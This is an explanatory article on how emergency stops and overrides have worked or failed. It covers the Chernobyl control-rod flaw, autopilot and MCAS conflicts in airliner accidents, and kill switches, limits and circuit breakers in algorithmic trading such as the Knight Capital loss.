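The shutdown button at Chernobyl had a worse flaw, because it could raise the reactor's power for the first few seconds instead of lowering it. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, explained the flaw and revised the group's earlier account, which had mostly blamed the operators.

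A Chernobyl-type reactor contains graphite, which helps sustain the nuclear chain reaction, and cooling water, which absorbs some of the neutrons. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing many more. Each of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. When operators raised a rod, the graphite kept water out of the channel, so raising the rod sped up the reaction more.

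When a rod was fully raised, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with a column of water beneath it. Pressing the button sent the rods down, and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Because the water had been absorbing neutrons, replacing it with graphite added reactivity there for a few seconds, which pushed the chain reaction to grow. The absorbing part of the rod was meanwhile entering from the top, but full insertion took about 18 seconds.

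The effect did little harm in ordinary operation because many rods were already partly inserted. During a test on the night of 26 April 1986, the operators had raised nearly all of them, well beyond what the rules allowed. When they pressed the button, the power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor. INSAG-7 concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor, although the design had other serious weaknesses. Nobody has established for certain why the operators pressed the button at that moment.

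Chernobyl is a strong argument for ISO's principle that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing a stop, although the principle was written for machinery. The operators could not have weighed the consequences, because nobody had properly explained the danger of pressing the stop to them. Specialists had known about it for more than two years, since measurements in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had a reactor of the same family. The chief designer's organisation told other plants that it would change the design, but it did not do so before the accident.

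Plants with the same kind of reactor were retrofitted afterwards. They first limited how far the rods could be withdrawn, so that some absorber always remained in the core. Engineers then redesigned the rods to remove the column of water under the graphite, and cut the time for full insertion from about 18 seconds to 12. They also added separate fast shutdown rods that could enter the core in about 2.5 seconds.

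## Why did some cockpit overrides work and others fail?

Switching off an aircraft in flight does not make it safe, so pilots who override the automation have to do its work themselves, sometimes within seconds and with the aircraft already out of balance. A cockpit override therefore has to both stop the automation and leave an aircraft that a person can fly.

### Disconnecting and overpowering

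The current US certification rule for autopilots on large aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires a quick disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel, within reach while the pilot is flying. A light and a sound must alert both pilots when the autopilot disconnects, so that neither thinks it is still flying the aircraft. In normal conditions, disconnecting must not disturb the flight path more than slightly. Even in rare conditions, recovering must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

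The rule also covers a pilot who forgets the button and pushes or pulls the controls. The autopilot must not create a hazard when the crew applies force against it. A designer can make the autopilot disconnect under force or let the pilot overpower it safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote this requirement after several accidents and injuries. The trade magazine report *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (AIN, 2006) describes it as an addition for future designs, so older aircraft types could keep flying without it.

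Even after the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the flight computers can resist or limit the pilot's commands. On Boeing's 777, they make the wheel harder to turn when the pilot banks too steeply, but the pilot can still turn it. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, the computers normally prevent the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls (loses much of its lift), however hard the pilot pulls.

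Boeing's approach suits a pilot who has a good reason to exceed a limit or who knows that the computer is wrong. Airbus's suits a frightened pilot, who can pull back as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without stalling. But an enforced limit is reliable only if its data are correct, and in two incidents described below they were false. The aircraft in the three worst accidents here, the Airbus A300-600R and the Boeing 737 MAX, fit neither approach neatly because both have older, largely mechanical controls with automatic functions added.

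### China Airlines 140

A pilot raises or lowers an airliner's nose with two surfaces at the tail. The control column moves the elevators, hinged panels that act at once. They are attached to the much larger stabiliser, which tilts slowly and sets the aircraft's balance, or trim, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the column.

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600R was flying by hand on approach to Nagoya, Japan. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, he accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. This put the aircraft into go-around mode, which is used for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The captain told him to disengage the mode, but they did not manage to. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of them switched on both autopilots,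 possibly to bring the aircraft back to its landing path.

The autopilots were still in go-around mode, so they raised the nose. The first officer pushed the column forward to keep descending. On this aircraft, pushing the column moved the elevators but did not disconnect the autopilots, which kept control of the stabiliser and tilted it further to counter his input. Within eighteen seconds the stabiliser had moved from 5.3 degrees to 12.3, close to its limit.

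The crew then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic stall protection added engine thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, tried to continue the landing, then gave up and applied power to climb. The aircraft rose steeply, stalled and crashed less than two minutes after the first slip, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The pilots had few clues that the stabiliser was moving. Indicators and a pair of rotating wheels showed its position, but they were outside the pilots' normal view and the cockpit was dark. Airbus's original design included a sound that warned of stabiliser movement even in automatic flight. British regulators complained that it sounded too often during automatic landings, so Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. Airbus could have kept a warning for long or extreme movements, which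 would have met the complaint and might have alerted this crew.

The pilots also lacked clear instructions. The manual described overpowering the autopilot as protection against a malfunction but prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally, and gave no way to tell the two situations apart. The captain may have relied on his experience of the Boeing 747. The switches pilots use to trim the aircraft did not help, because in go-around mode they neither disconnected the autopilot nor moved the stabiliser, according to a letter from the NTSB (1994).

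Airbus had developed a remedy before the Nagoya accident. In three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, pilots' control inputs had opposed the autopilot's. After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a function that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force, but it did not cover go-around mode. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that extended the function to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that this modification would have prevented the dangerous trim at Nagoya.

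Airbus had classified the modification as "recommended" and had not clearly explained its background, so China Airlines decided to fit it only when a flight control computer needed repair. The airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, but none failed in the ten months between the bulletin and the crash, which delayed the modification. After the crash, Taiwan's authorities ordered the airline to act promptly, and it finished the work in about four months.

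After the modification, the same conflict could still arise below 400 feet. The FAA later fixed this by requiring the disconnection at any height, according to Aviation Week's *FAA AMENDS A300/310 AD*.

Forcing an autopilot to disconnect by pulling against it can also be dangerous. On Japan Airlines flight 706, in 1997, the captain thought the aircraft was about to exceed its maximum speed and pulled on the column with the autopilot still on. At about 50 pounds of force the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft responded abruptly to the force he had built up. The NTSB describes an immediate upward lurch of 2.3 g, more than twice the force of gravity, followed by further oscillations that injured people on board. This is why the current rule requires a way to disconnect the autopilot and also limits how much disconnecting it may disturb the aircraft.

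### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They made the aircraft handle differently when its nose was high, and Boeing added a function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to compensate. It worked as follows:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight.
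2. If this angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, for up to about ten seconds.
3. If a pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high.

One faulty vane could therefore trigger the same movement repeatedly. The autopilot's disconnect button could not stop it, because MCAS operated only when the autopilot was already off. The pilots had three other ways to respond.

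| Control | Effect on MCAS | What the pilot could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column | None | Oppose the stabiliser with the elevators, at growing physical effort |
| Electric trim switches on the control wheel | Interrupted it, for at least five seconds | Move the stabiliser with its motor |
| Cutout switches between the pilots | Stopped it until someone switched them back | Move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand |

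On earlier 737s, pulling the column against an automatic trim movement stopped that movement. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling the column. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that Boeing reasoned a pilot could still counter MCAS with the column alone. In a simulator test in December 2018, after the first accident, investigators and Boeing found that two unopposed MCAS activations made the column too heavy to move.

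Boeing also changed the cutout switches. On the previous model, one switch cut off only the automatic trim, while the other cut off the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch cut off both. With the older layout, a crew could have stopped MCAS and kept their electric trim, but only if they knew the wiring and departed from the checklist, which told pilots of both models to use both switches.

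In its safety analysis, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three to four seconds. The first two crews to face the fault took about eight seconds. On the first accident flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.3 units on the cockpit scale in ten seconds. At that rate it would have moved about 0.9 units in four seconds and 1.8 in eight, so the slower response doubled the movement the pilots had to reverse. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesia's investigators as finding that the assumptions, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect".

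### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX and did not detect that it read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, Lion Air 043, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, a warning that the aircraft is close to a stall, and continued for the whole flight. MCAS then lowered the nose repeatedly. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor within minutes and trimmed by hand until they landed in Jakarta, according to aviationnews.eu.

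The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because neither the manual nor their training mentioned it. They only had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving on its own and remember the switches. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit also helped them.

After landing, the crew reported several malfunctions, but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) says the aircraft also lacked the alert that would have shown them the two vanes disagreed. The successful override had hidden how serious the fault was, and a different crew took off in the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air 610, with the same vane still fitted.

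Soon after take-off the new crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS acted for ten seconds. The captain extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, though he probably did not know it. About two and a half minutes later the flaps were up again and MCAS resumed. It acted 21 times over the next five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not cover the stabiliser, and he was still working through it while answering air traffic control.

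The captain's trimming worked as an improvised override as long as he kept doing it. He then asked the first officer to take over, and the cockpit timeline records no explanation of what he had been doing. In the last minute, MCAS ran for more than twenty seconds, but the first officer trimmed against it for only ten. By the end he was pulling with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

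The two flights are close to a natural experiment because the same aircraft had the same fault on both, a few hours apart. Correctly identifying the problem was probably decisive, but one crew also had a third pilot to look for it, and two flights are not enough to separate these effects.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off on 10 March 2019, four months after Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to use the cutout switches for this fault. Soon after take-off, the left vane read 74.5 degrees and the right one about 15. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB, MCAS first acted at 05:40:00 and the crew cut off the stabiliser motor 38 seconds later. The override worked, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued another command five seconds after the cutoff.

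But the nose was still far too low. The stabiliser was at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS first acted, and the motor that could have moved it back was off. About a minute after the cutout, the first officer tried to turn the wheel by hand and said it was not working. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and at high speed the air pressed on the tail so hard that the wheel became very difficult or impossible to turn.

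The electric trim then briefly worked again, so someone must have switched the motor back on. Five seconds after the last input, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, to 1 unit. The crew pulled with up to 110 pounds of force but could not raise the nose, and all 157 people on board died.

On Lion Air 610, eight seconds of electric trim moved the stabiliser about 1.6 units. At that rate, the Ethiopian crew would have needed to trim for roughly twelve more seconds before cutting off the motor. They used the right switches, but too early.

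The EAIB blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also faulted the crew for not reducing power when the overspeed warning sounded (AIN, 2022). AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that French investigators criticized the Ethiopian report too.

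Reducing power would have made the wheel easier to turn, so the NTSB has a point. But the crew faced a false stall warning at the same time, and a pilot who fears a stall normally wants more speed. The NTSB's argument shows that recovery was possible, which is much weaker than showing that most crews could be expected to recover.

### From an emergency procedure to a redesign

Boeing's bulletin of November 2018 directed crews to the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command. *Boeing Bulletin*, a copy on a pilots' forum, explains how a faulty vane could push the nose down but does not name MCAS. In a note, Boeing added that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches. This step mattered most on Ethiopian 302, but Boeing presented it as an option rather than a required first step.

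Regulators required airlines to pass on these instructions but not to train pilots to use them. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB wanted the Ethiopian report to name the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a cause. The airline could have done more than the little that regulators required.

After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020 with new software and training.

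| | Procedure of November 2018 | Redesign of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One vane gives a false reading | The crew must work out what is happening | The computers compare both vanes and disable MCAS for the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Continues until the crew uses the cutout switches | MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high |
| Physical effort | Can exceed a pilot's strength | The column alone can always overcome MCAS |
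| Preparation | Written instructions | Simulator training |

The procedure relied on pilots to override a dangerous function, and the redesign mostly removed the need for them to do so. Boeing had originally assumed that pilots could counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column, and with the redesign they can. The cutout switches still disable electric trim as well as MCAS, but crews are much less likely to need them for MCAS.

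After the redesign, a faulty vane could still shake the control column. On all three flights, a false stall warning went on for minutes while the pilots tried to think, and they had no approved way to silence it. When European regulators cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, they explicitly allowed crews to stop the shaking once they knew the warning was false. Canada also adopted a procedure for stopping it with a circuit breaker.

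A US law passed in December 2022 requires Boeing to provide a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, along with a better system for measuring the angle of attack. New MAX aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest model, and existing aircraft must have them within three years of that date. Any delay in certifying the 737-10 therefore also postpones the retrofit for aircraft that already carry passengers.

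### When enforced limits act on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth when one of its three air data units, which process readings from outside sensors, began sending brief false spikes. The flight computers had a filter for such errors, but it could not handle this pattern. The computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, which at first seemed to have no effect.

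The nose dropped again a few minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. Many of the injured had not been wearing seat belts. The protection had overruled the pilot for only a couple of seconds, but people were already hitting the ceiling by then, too soon for any procedure to have worked.

Airbus afterwards gave crews a procedure for switching off the faulty unit as soon as they saw signs of the fault. When a similar fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew used the procedure and returned to Perth without a sudden drop. That outcome is encouraging, but such faults seldom caused a drop anyway.

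On 5 November 2014, the pilots of Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao in Spain, had more time. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen at almost the same angle. Since the computers rejected whichever reading disagreed with the other two, they ignored the only vane that worked. As the aircraft climbed, the computers interpreted the frozen readings as an approaching stall and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off, and the pilots then had to keep pulling back on their sidesticks to stay level.

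This gave the crew time to contact the airline's technicians on the ground. The crew then switched off one of the three air data units, and the computers changed to a mode without the faulty protection. The flight continued to Munich and nobody was hurt. A month later, European regulators issued an emergency procedure for similar aircraft, in which the crew switches off two of the units.

Airbus provides no switch for the stall protection itself, so crews override it indirectly by removing the data it needs. This works because the computers then leave the pilot in control and the flight controls still have full power. By contrast, the MAX's cutout switches stopped the fault but also disabled the best tool for correcting its effects.

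In a more recent incident, pilots had nothing to switch off. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command, injuring several people. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight control computers on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. European regulators ordered airlines to correct the problem before the next passenger flight. Most aircraft needed an earlier version of the software, which engineers on the ground already had and could reinstall in a few hours. Airlines completed most of the work within days.

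### Knowledge, effort and precision

Pilots need to know that an override exists and what state it leaves the aircraft in, but they often cannot practise it realistically. After the Nagoya crash, French and Taiwanese officials said that the simulator in Thailand where China Airlines trained its crews did not reproduce the effect of overpowering the autopilot in go-around mode. In 2019, Boeing admitted that its MAX simulators did not correctly reproduce some flight conditions, including how hard the trim wheel becomes to turn at high speed. A crew could have practised the cutout procedure in one of these simulators and wrongly concluded that the wheel was easy to turn.

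Physical effort is easier for designers to control. US rules set 75 pounds as the most a pilot should have to push or pull with both hands for a short time. Both MAX crews that crashed had to exceed this. A designer could also require that a pilot of average strength can move every manual backup at the highest speed the aircraft is likely to reach during the fault.

It is less clear whether a more precise override is better. Turning off only the faulty function leaves the pilot less to do, but the pilot has to diagnose the fault more accurately. If the Lufthansa crew had disconnected only the air data unit with the working vane, the two frozen vanes would have remained connected. A single switch that turns off everything requires almost no diagnosis, but the pilot then has to take over everything it turned off. That switch may be better when the crew has five seconds to act, provided the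 aircraft is still easy to fly. Crews with several minutes and help from the ground have time to be more precise.

Nagoya and Ethiopian 302 also show that stopping an automatic function does not undo what it has already done. In both cases the crew switched the automation off, but the stabiliser stayed where the automation had put it. A better override would have returned the stabiliser to a position that let the pilots control the aircraft, or at least shown them how far they still had to move it.

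## What did trading firms and exchanges learn about stopping algorithms?

A trading firm can usually stop a faulty program by disconnecting its computers from the exchange. But the firm still owns whatever the program has bought, much as the stabiliser at Nagoya stayed where the autopilot had put it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

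The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight's procedures did not require a second person to check the installation.

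The first warning came at 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system at Knight began sending 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter, so it never registered that an order was complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes.

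Senior staff saw when the market opened that one account was filling up with shares. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source these shares were coming from.

Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

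Going back to the previous version is a common remedy when software fails just after an update, so the team's guess was understandable. But that remedy works only if the new version is faulty, and here the fault was in the old one. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whichever version was faulty.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

If Knight's losses had built up evenly, the rate would have been:

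$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

If losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. But the attempted repair probably made losses grow faster in the later minutes, so an early stop would probably have saved even more. The total also depended on the prices Knight got when it later sold the shares.

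An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together these positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

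A limit that low might have caused unnecessary shutdowns, because the account also held shares for ordinary reasons. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the program in about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

### Why the existing rule did not prevent it

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block an order before it goes out if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. The controls must also block likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an implausible price or size. Most of the rule had applied since July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure.

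Knight had checked its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. But the check mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had controls on orders going into SMARS, but nothing compared those orders with the ones coming out.

Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used weekend test data to produce real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It added safeguards to that system and an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only the changes that would prevent the exact same problem.

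Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The accident cost 38 times as much, so the firm already had a much stronger financial reason than the penalty to build a stop. Knight seems to have lacked someone whose job was to imagine how SMARS could fail.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

A stop built in beforehand had worked much better two years earlier. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Much of the early selling was on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

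The market was already falling when a fund manager's program began a large sale of E-Minis. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, CME's automatic "stop logic" function paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.

Stop logic exists because many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next trader's order, and so on. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that stop logic interrupts this cascade and gives others time to enter new orders.

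The E-Mini began to recover after the pause, and a large fund that follows the same index recovered soon after. CME Group (2010) credited its pause with the recovery. CME had an interest in saying so, but an SEC presentation (2010) also dates the rebound to the pause. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the end of its selling does not explain the rebound. Buyers might still have returned without a pause. The market also remained fragile, with far fewer orders waiting than before, according to FIA.

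Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause mainly gave other programs time to respond, under conditions people had set beforehand. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

The pause applied only to futures. Buyers also disappeared from the market for many individual shares and funds, some of which traded for a cent. At the time, firms required to quote prices continuously could post "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that the firms never expected anyone to accept them. When all the serious offers to buy were gone, sellers' orders matched with the stub quotes.

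That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 price. In their joint report of September 2010, the regulators counted more than 20,000 such trades in over 300 shares and funds.

Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash. An investor who sold at $15 got the shares back, because that price was 62.5 per cent lower. An investor who sold at $17, which was 57.5 per cent lower, had to accept a loss of $23 a share. Cancellation could also hurt people who had helped to steady the market. If a trader bought at $15 and resold at $38, her purchase was cancelled but she still had to deliver the shares she had resold. If she had to buy replacements at $40, she lost $2 a share.

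The exchanges chose the 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades after the crash, so nobody buying during it could know which trades would stand. That uncertainty gives buyers a good reason to stay out of a falling market, and prices fall further without them. CME Group called for uniform standards set in advance, and the stock exchanges later adopted fixed thresholds. Under these, they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks in 2012, so Knight had to keep nearly all of its unwanted positions.

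### Four layers of protection

US share trading now has several kinds of stop, and the EU has similar requirements for trading firms.

| Layer | What triggers it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order or a running total exceeds a limit set by the firm | The order, before it reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | Usually a person at the firm | The firm's waiting orders and, in some designs, its new ones |
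| Price band | A share's price moves too far from its recent average | Trading in that share, usually for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | All US share trading, for 15 minutes or, at 20 per cent, for the rest of the day |

The pre-trade limits in RTS 6, the EU's regulation for trading firms, cover each order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often a program can repeat a trade without human approval. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue. Firms must have hard blocks, and the authority strongly recommends adding soft ones.

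ESMA also says that a firm should compare the running total with the customer's original order, as well as checking each small order separately, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot keep trading. This comparison would have caught Knight's fault, because each small order could look normal while the total far exceeded what customers had asked for.

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw all its unexecuted orders, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys summarises it. Cancelling orders alone would not have saved Knight, because the faulty server would have kept sending new ones. Global Trading's *Australia considers mandating kill switches for AI algo development* quotes a broader definition from the Australian regulator ASIC, which includes controls that suspend or limit automated trading as well as controls that cancel orders.

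EU firms must also have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch their programs in real time. Someone is then more likely to order a stop even if the trader wants to continue. Supervisors do not accept an IT department as the independent team, because it usually lacks the power to challenge a trader. Knight had relied mainly on its technology staff.

US exchanges began to introduce the current price bands in 2013, in response to the flash crash. For shares in large companies, the band normally extends 5 per cent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Trades cannot take place outside it. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

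Price bands and circuit breakers protect the market, but they may not protect a firm from its own program. The SEC found that in about half of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, the firm accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to a price movement of over 5 per cent. In the other half, at least one of these figures was lower. A program can therefore lose a lot of money in shares whose prices barely move, and only the firm's own limits are likely to stop it.

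### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet traded. It cannot reverse completed trades, so the firm keeps its open positions: shares it has bought and still owns, and shares it has sold without owning and must still buy.

When SMARS stopped, Knight held open positions worth about $6.65 billion. An average price move of 1% against the firm would have cost it another $66.5 million. Knight could sell slowly and risk further price changes, or sell quickly at worse prices. It sold most of the positions to Goldman Sachs at a discount, and needed new capital from investors within days.

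Stopping a program that is working correctly can also create a dangerous position. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and plans to sell $50 million of futures, so that a fall in the market will cost it almost nothing. If someone presses the kill switch after the shares have traded but before the futures have, the firm holds the shares with no protection. A 2 per cent fall would then cost it $1 million.

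A trading firm is in a safe state when its open positions are small or offset each other, and reaching that state may require more trading. A better kill switch could block orders that increase the firm's risk but allow orders that reduce it. The firm would also need someone with the authority to manage the positions, and a way to trade without the program it has just stopped.

### Trading halts that misfired

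On 24 August 2015, the new price bands caused widespread disruption. US shares fell sharply at the opening after a steep drop in China, and the S&P 500 was soon down about 5 per cent. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, but SEC staff later counted more than 1,200 halts in fewer than 500 individual shares and funds. Many of these therefore stopped several times.

Exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share, were the worst affected. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying the fund when it is cheap and selling the shares inside it. That morning, many shares had opened late or were halted, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth. They withdrew or offered very low prices, and some funds fell more than 20 per cent while their holdings fell much less. This led to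 more halts, some while prices were recovering.

Each halt followed its rule correctly, but nobody had designed the halts to work well together. Pausing one share gives traders time to think, but pausing hundreds at once can take away the prices they need to make decisions. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a halt, so that trading is less likely to stop again immediately.

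China's circuit breaker failed more completely. It came into force on 4 January 2016 and covered the whole share market. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, the main index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. Both halts were triggered on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended about half an hour after it began. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

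The two thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, prices had to fall only about two more percentage points to close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to sell immediately. In the US, the second threshold is six points below the first.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that the prospect of a halt can bring about the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose a fund has to raise $10 million by the evening and the market is down 6 per cent. If trading halts at 7 per cent, the fund may be unable to sell, so it sells immediately. Others do the same, and the price falls to 7 per cent faster than it would have without the rule. Economists call this the magnet effect.

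Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled the effects of circuit breakers mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and raises the chance that the market will reach the threshold for halting trading. The model shows that this can happen among rational investors, but not how large the effect is in practice.

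China's circuit breaker may have sped up the selling on those two days, but it was probably not the main reason for the market's decline. The securities regulator cited a magnet effect when it suspended the rule, though investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic figures, a falling currency, and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices also kept falling after the rule ended, and the CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value over the month.

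The US market provided evidence against the idea that halts cause panic in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent, enough to trigger a trading halt, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. After trading resumed, the index never fell to the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days, as it might have if the halts had caused panic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

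This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exchanges were judging their own rule and because three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush before the halt. Still, those days suggest that a first halt need not start a run towards a second when the thresholds are far apart.

The magnet effect is hard to measure because a market that reaches a threshold is usually falling fast already. Researchers would see faster selling just before a halt even if no trader knew the rule existed. A fair test would compare similar falls with and without a circuit breaker, but falls of 7 per cent in a day are rare.

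### Do firms test their kill switches?

A kill switch may fail when someone needs it, just as a plant's shutdown valve may stick after standing open for years. Trading software also changes much more often than a valve does. A new program may connect to an exchange by a route the old switch does not cover, and nobody will know until they test the switch.

Recent reviews by regulators reveal little about what trading firms and exchanges learned about stopping algorithms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found that all had adequate pre-trade controls, and that many could block an order before it left the firm's own systems. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, compliance staff did not understand them well, or tests covered too few market conditions. The review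 does not mention kill switches.

According to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, the regulator asked two firms to attest that they would make progress and had sent no further data requests since the review.

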